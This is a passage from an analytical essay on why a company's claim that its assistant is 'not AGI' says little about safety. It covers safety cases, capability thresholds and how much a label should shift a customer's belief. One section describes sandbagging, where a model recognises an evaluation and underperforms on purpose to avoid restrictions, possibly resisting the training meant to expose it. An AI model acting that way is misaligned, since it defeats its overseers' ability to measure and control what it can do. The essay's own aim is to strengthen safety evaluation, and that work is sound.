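The argument also needs "AGI" to mean the same thing throughout, and a definition chosen to fit the product can hide a change of meaning. Suppose the product is called "not AGI" because it isn't self-aware. If "AGI" means a machine that can do nearly everything people can, it may be reasonable to fear AGI, but it might not have to be self-aware. If "AGI" means a self-aware machine, there is little reason to think that all the danger comes from AGI. The argument sounds convincing because listeners picture the powerful machine when they agree that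 AGI is dangerous, and the self-aware one when they agree that the product isn't AGI.

A company can also change its definition as the product improves. While the assistant forgets every conversation, the company says AGI requires memory. A year later, it adds memory and says AGI requires consciousness. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from someone who profits from the verdict to a safety standard that the regulated firm wrote for itself. The standard may be technically sound, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of it.

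Sometimes nobody has checked that the property is missing. "We have seen no sign of long-term goals" easily becomes "it has no long-term goals", although the two statements need very different evidence. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that evaluations can prove the presence of problems but not their absence. If an assistant does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a tester who runs 500 independent sessions has a 61% chance of missing it. It would take about 3,000 sessions to reduce that chance to 5%. So testing can show that a behaviour is probably rare, which is often good enough. It can't do even that for conscious experience, which has no agreed test.

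A property can also be missing from each part of a system but present in the whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two components can be unable to reach a forbidden result separately but able to reach it together. The proof needs only two abilities and a harmful result that requires both. For example, one of the company's assistants might be able to read the payroll but not send anything outside the office, while another can email anyone but can't open the payroll. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but they can do it together if someone gives them a shared folder.

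Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the combinations cause harm. But it does mean that checking the parts separately, however carefully, can't replace checking the whole. Clymer and colleagues recommend assessing each subsystem alone and then looking for harms that could arise from interactions between them. A statement that the bare model has no memory and can't act would be only the beginning of such an assessment.

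Finally, someone may add the missing property later. The delivery manager who removed the assistant's approval step did this by changing one setting. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why such changes are tempting. They use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is mostly performance. A higher tax creates a stronger incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is a proposal to build only AI as weak as that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the proposal because better systems are so useful. Leaving out memory or autonomy also imposes a safety tax, though a smaller one.

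Listing several missing properties may not help much. Suppose a company says its assistant lacks the four usual properties, and each has a 10% chance of appearing within a year. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four appear is one in 10,000. But if a single update would supply all four, the chance is 10%, the same as for one property. Dung and Mai make this point about safety techniques in general. They compared seven techniques, including the Scientist AI, against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques have many of these failures in common.

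### A proof that safe systems cannot be AGI

A mathematical result might seem to put the link between safety and AGI on firmer ground. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system can't be safe, trusted and AGI all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
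- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. It concerns a system, A, meant to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. In the simplest version, A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. We can then write a program, G, that uses A to check whether G itself will stop. If A outputs "yes", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once.

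Suppose A answers that G will stop. Then G runs forever, and A has made a false claim, which a safe system never does. So A must answer something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be certain that G stops, but A can never give that answer. A person can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't AGI.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that involve chance, and to planning and finding paths in a network. In the network version, a person can prove in a few lines that no path leads from one point to another, while a safe and trusted system needs almost as many steps as the network has points. A similar limit still applies when they relax the definition of safety so that a system only has to state probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones.

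The proof is valid, but what it implies depends almost entirely on the definitions. This sense of "safe" excludes an assistant that adds up a single invoice wrongly but includes one that accurately explains how to break into a bank. The definition of AGI is just as unusual, because failing at one problem disqualifies a system. DeepMind's levels are based on performance across most tasks, so a failure on G would hardly matter there. Panigrahy and Sharan say that readers may call their standard "superintelligence" if they prefer, and that more relaxed definitions might allow a system to have all three properties.

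The comparison with people is also limited, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better overall. Someone could write a program that asks Maria whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she says. Maria can't give a correct answer, but a colleague who knows that she never makes false claims can work out what the program will do. Similarly, a second AI system that trusted A could probably solve G. Panigrahy and Sharan also point out that training a successor to solve G doesn't remove the problem, since someone can write a new G about the successor.

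Even with these definitions, the theorem doesn't help a company argue that its system is safe because it isn't AGI. The theorem states that a safe and trusted system isn't AGI, but the company needs the converse, that a system that isn't AGI is safe. A chatbot that says Paris is in Spain isn't AGI, but it isn't safe in this sense either. The paper is now titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which replaces "safe" and "AGI" with more modest terms. Few readers would take a theorem with that title as evidence about whether an assistant could help a criminal.

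*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion, that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". But it defines a general system as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself, and no algorithm can extend a safety check across every change such a system makes. An algorithm can still certify a general system at one fixed moment. An assistant that could never modify itself would not be AGI by this definition, even if it did every office job better than people. The paper adds that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle, so a developer who cites the theorem still has to test the product.

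### Arguments from inability

Engineers in other industries argue for safety more directly, using a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular operating environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A system's owners maintain its safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

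Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use in a safety case, and illustrate them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Kind of argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions |
| Control | Is in jail | Couldn't cause the harm because of restrictions around it |
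| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause the harm but reliably behaves well |
| Deference | Can't get at it, says the head of the security firm | Is safe in the judgment of a credible AI adviser |

A not-AGI claim can mix several of these arguments. If the assistant has to wait for a manager's approval, its safety depends on that restriction, and the company needs to show that the assistant can't get around it. A lack of harmful goals is a reason to trust the assistant's behaviour, but not much evidence of what it can do. Frozen weights support the claim that an inability found in testing will last, but they aren't a separate reason for safety. Only an argument from inability implies that the assistant couldn't do the damage even if someone removed every restriction.

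In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first names a harm by specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the attacker has technical skills but no expertise in security, and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The harm would be that the model makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

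Testing that on a real power grid would be dangerous, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need similar skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest puzzles in which the player exploits a flaw to find a hidden string. People with different levels of skill also try the puzzles, so the developer knows what score would indicate real help to an attacker. The developer then tests the model and tries hard to get its best performance, using better prompts, tools, scaffolds and extra training, because a failure caused only by a poor prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

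The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That assumption is sensible for people but may be less reliable for AI, whose abilities are often uneven in ways that human abilities aren't. A model might fail a beginner's exercise because of an awkward file format, then do well on something much harder.

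The argument also needs a margin, because attackers may get more out of a model than its testers did. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, suppose a developer becomes concerned at a score of 60% on these easier tasks, and better scaffolds typically add 15 points within a year. A model that scores 20% would probably still be well below 60% a year later, but one that scores 50% could pass it without any change to its weights.

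Conditions for review matter for the same reason. Under Goemans and colleagues' template, the developer watches for new kinds of attack and has written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency. A developer that has published the weights can't take the model offline, because other people will have copies, so the decision to publish needs a more cautious argument from the start. Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to keep checking whether the case holds and to revoke the certificate if it doesn't. They also recommend that outside experts prepare a "risk case" against the system, so that the people deciding hear both sides, as in a trial.

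| | "Our assistant is not AGI" | A good inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usually unstated | A specific attacker, method and target |
| Evidence | A missing property | Failure at tasks that resemble the harm |
| Margin | None | Failure at easier versions too |
| What would refute it | A disagreement about definitions may be all there is | Success at the tasks |
| Review | None | Monitoring, with procedures for revision and withdrawal |

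An inability argument can also be self-serving. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, which is much like choosing a definition of AGI that the product doesn't meet. But outsiders can examine the tasks, propose better ones and run the test again. Developers also have strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable model, so an emergency procedure may be of little use if only the developer can start it.

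A harder problem is that an inability argument treats failure as a sign that the model lacks the ability. That is reasonable for a bridge or a pump, which can't detect an inspection. But a model that can recognise a test might do badly on purpose, perhaps because it has learned that developers restrict models that do well. Researchers call this sandbagging. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily sandbag, but it could do badly only when tested, and the tester can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

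In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Models have since become much better at telling tests from real use, so developers can no longer rely on that judgment. Developers can check for a hidden ability by training the model on correct solutions to the test tasks. If the model has been hiding the ability, its score should rise sharply. But the check can miss an ability if the example solutions are poor or the model would solve the problem in a different way. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training, and that researchers don't yet understand well when the method works.

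Inability arguments also work only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on them and later ones to need other arguments, because models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of inability arguments as "weak". They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to pay for copies of itself. If they are right, a developer may be unable to use an inability argument well before its system meets a demanding definition of AGI. The developer could still call the system "not AGI", but would have to rely on control or trustworthiness to show that it was safe.

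### Thresholds that do not mention AGI

Developers' own safety rules are mostly based on specific abilities. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer adds safeguards. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to take particular measures to protect a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. To apply that rule, someone has to find out whether the model can do this, but not whether it is generally intelligent or conscious.

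OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. OpenAI announced this on 1 September, two days before its president began talking about an "AGI era".

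The classification led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's cyber abilities. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers full access, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. For cyberattacks, OpenAI now relies on restrictions rather than arguing that its best model is unable to do serious harm. This is a control argument, so the evidence that matters is how well the restrictions work. People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can still agree on all of this.

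OpenAI's threshold is specific but not independent, because OpenAI wrote the framework, ran tests, judged the results and can change the rules. Still, an outside tester who doubts the classification can use the model to look for flaws in well-defended software and report what happened, while someone who doubts that a product is "not AGI" first has to find out what the company meant by the term.

### How much a label should change a customer's mind

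The difference between a label and a test can be put in numbers. The figures in this example are invented. A customer is considering an assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is safe. The company says that the assistant is not AGI. Suppose that 90% of developers with safe products would say this, and so would 80% of developers with risky ones, because nearly anyone can find a definition that their product doesn't meet. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the product is safe is now

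(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%.

The label has raised the customer's confidence by three percentage points. Now suppose the customer hears instead that the assistant passed a test that 90% of safe systems pass but only 10% of risky ones do. The chance is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%.

Safe products are as likely to have the label as to pass the test. The test is informative because risky products usually fail it. If the customer already knows the test result and then learns of the label, their confidence rises only from 90% to about 91%, assuming the two are independent.

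The same calculation shows how much deliberate underperformance could matter. Suppose the test looks for a dangerous ability, so that a system passes by failing the tasks, and half of the risky systems recognise the test and fail on purpose. The other half still pass 10% of the time, so 55% of risky systems now pass. A pass then raises the customer's confidence from 50% to only 62%. A pass is still better evidence than the label, but a customer who kept assuming 90% would be badly overconfident.

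A label also becomes less informative when it helps sell products. If customers start to prefer products that are "not AGI", developers of risky products have more reason to use the phrase. Once they use it as often as other developers do, it no longer helps customers identify risky products.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with measures of their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. A not-AGI claim instead presents a limit on capability as evidence of safety. A company could make both claims about the same product. In either case, the customer has to ask whether what was measured has much to do with the harm.

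There is some evidence that names affect how people judge a system. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with about 1,000 people in total, in which they called automated decision-making systems by different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how people perceived and evaluated the systems, including how complex they seemed and how much people trusted them. Langer and colleagues warn that companies could therefore choose terms strategically.

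That makes it plausible that "not AGI" reassures people, but neither study tested the phrase, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The phrase could even have the opposite effect, since a customer who had never thought of an office assistant as a possible AGI might worry more after reading a denial. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by giving people the same product description with and without the phrase and asking how closely they would check the assistant's work. Checking matters more than stated trust because the harm comes when a reassured customer removes a safeguard.

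### When the claim deserves some credit

The phrase "not AGI" can also describe a design decision. Bengio and colleagues propose specific measures to keep the Scientist AI from becoming an agent. If a later version began to pursue goals, outsiders could say the project had failed by its own standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence as useful tools for systems with safety-critical functions.

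A commitment like this can also affect decisions inside a company. Suppose the office assistant's makers have promised in writing that it will never act without approval. An engineer who wants to remove the approval step then has to persuade someone to break a public promise. Without the promise, the change might look like a minor improvement and go out with the next update.

Customers still need some way to distinguish a developer who has made such a commitment from one who has only borrowed the phrase. A not-AGI claim would be more credible if it met these conditions:

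- The developer states which definition of AGI it uses and which required property the system lacks. It chooses the definition before seeing the test results, and preferably takes one that somebody else wrote.
- It names the harm that the missing property is supposed to prevent, and explains why the system couldn't cause that harm without it.
- It describes the whole system that the claim covers, including the tools, memory and settings that customers can add.
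- It publishes evidence that the property is missing, with a margin for better scaffolds and for tests that the system may have recognised.
- People whom the developer doesn't control can examine the system, argue against the claim and publish what they find.
- The developer must report any change that could restore the property, and the claim lapses until someone has checked the new version.
- A false claim costs the developer something, such as liability for the resulting harm.

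Meeting these conditions would cost money, and a small company might struggle to meet them all. A firm that sells a route planner shouldn't need a panel of outside experts to say that the planner only displays routes. But the evidence should match the trust a company asks for. A company that wants customers to stop checking payments should expect more questions than one that only wants them to try the product.

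In the invented example, the conditions would work by making the claim harder for developers of risky products. If only 20% of them could make it and meet the conditions, while 90% of developers with safe products still did, the customer's confidence would rise from 50% to 82%. (If the paperwork also put off half of the developers with safe products, so that only 45% of them made the claim, it would rise to 69%.)

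A company that met the conditions might tell customers that its assistant can't pay anyone or contact anyone outside the office without a manager's approval. It might add that this applies to the current version with the listed tools, that an outside firm spent three weeks trying to get round the restriction, and that customers will hear within two days if anything changes. A customer could use every part of that statement to decide which checks to keep, and wouldn't need to know whether the assistant is AGI.
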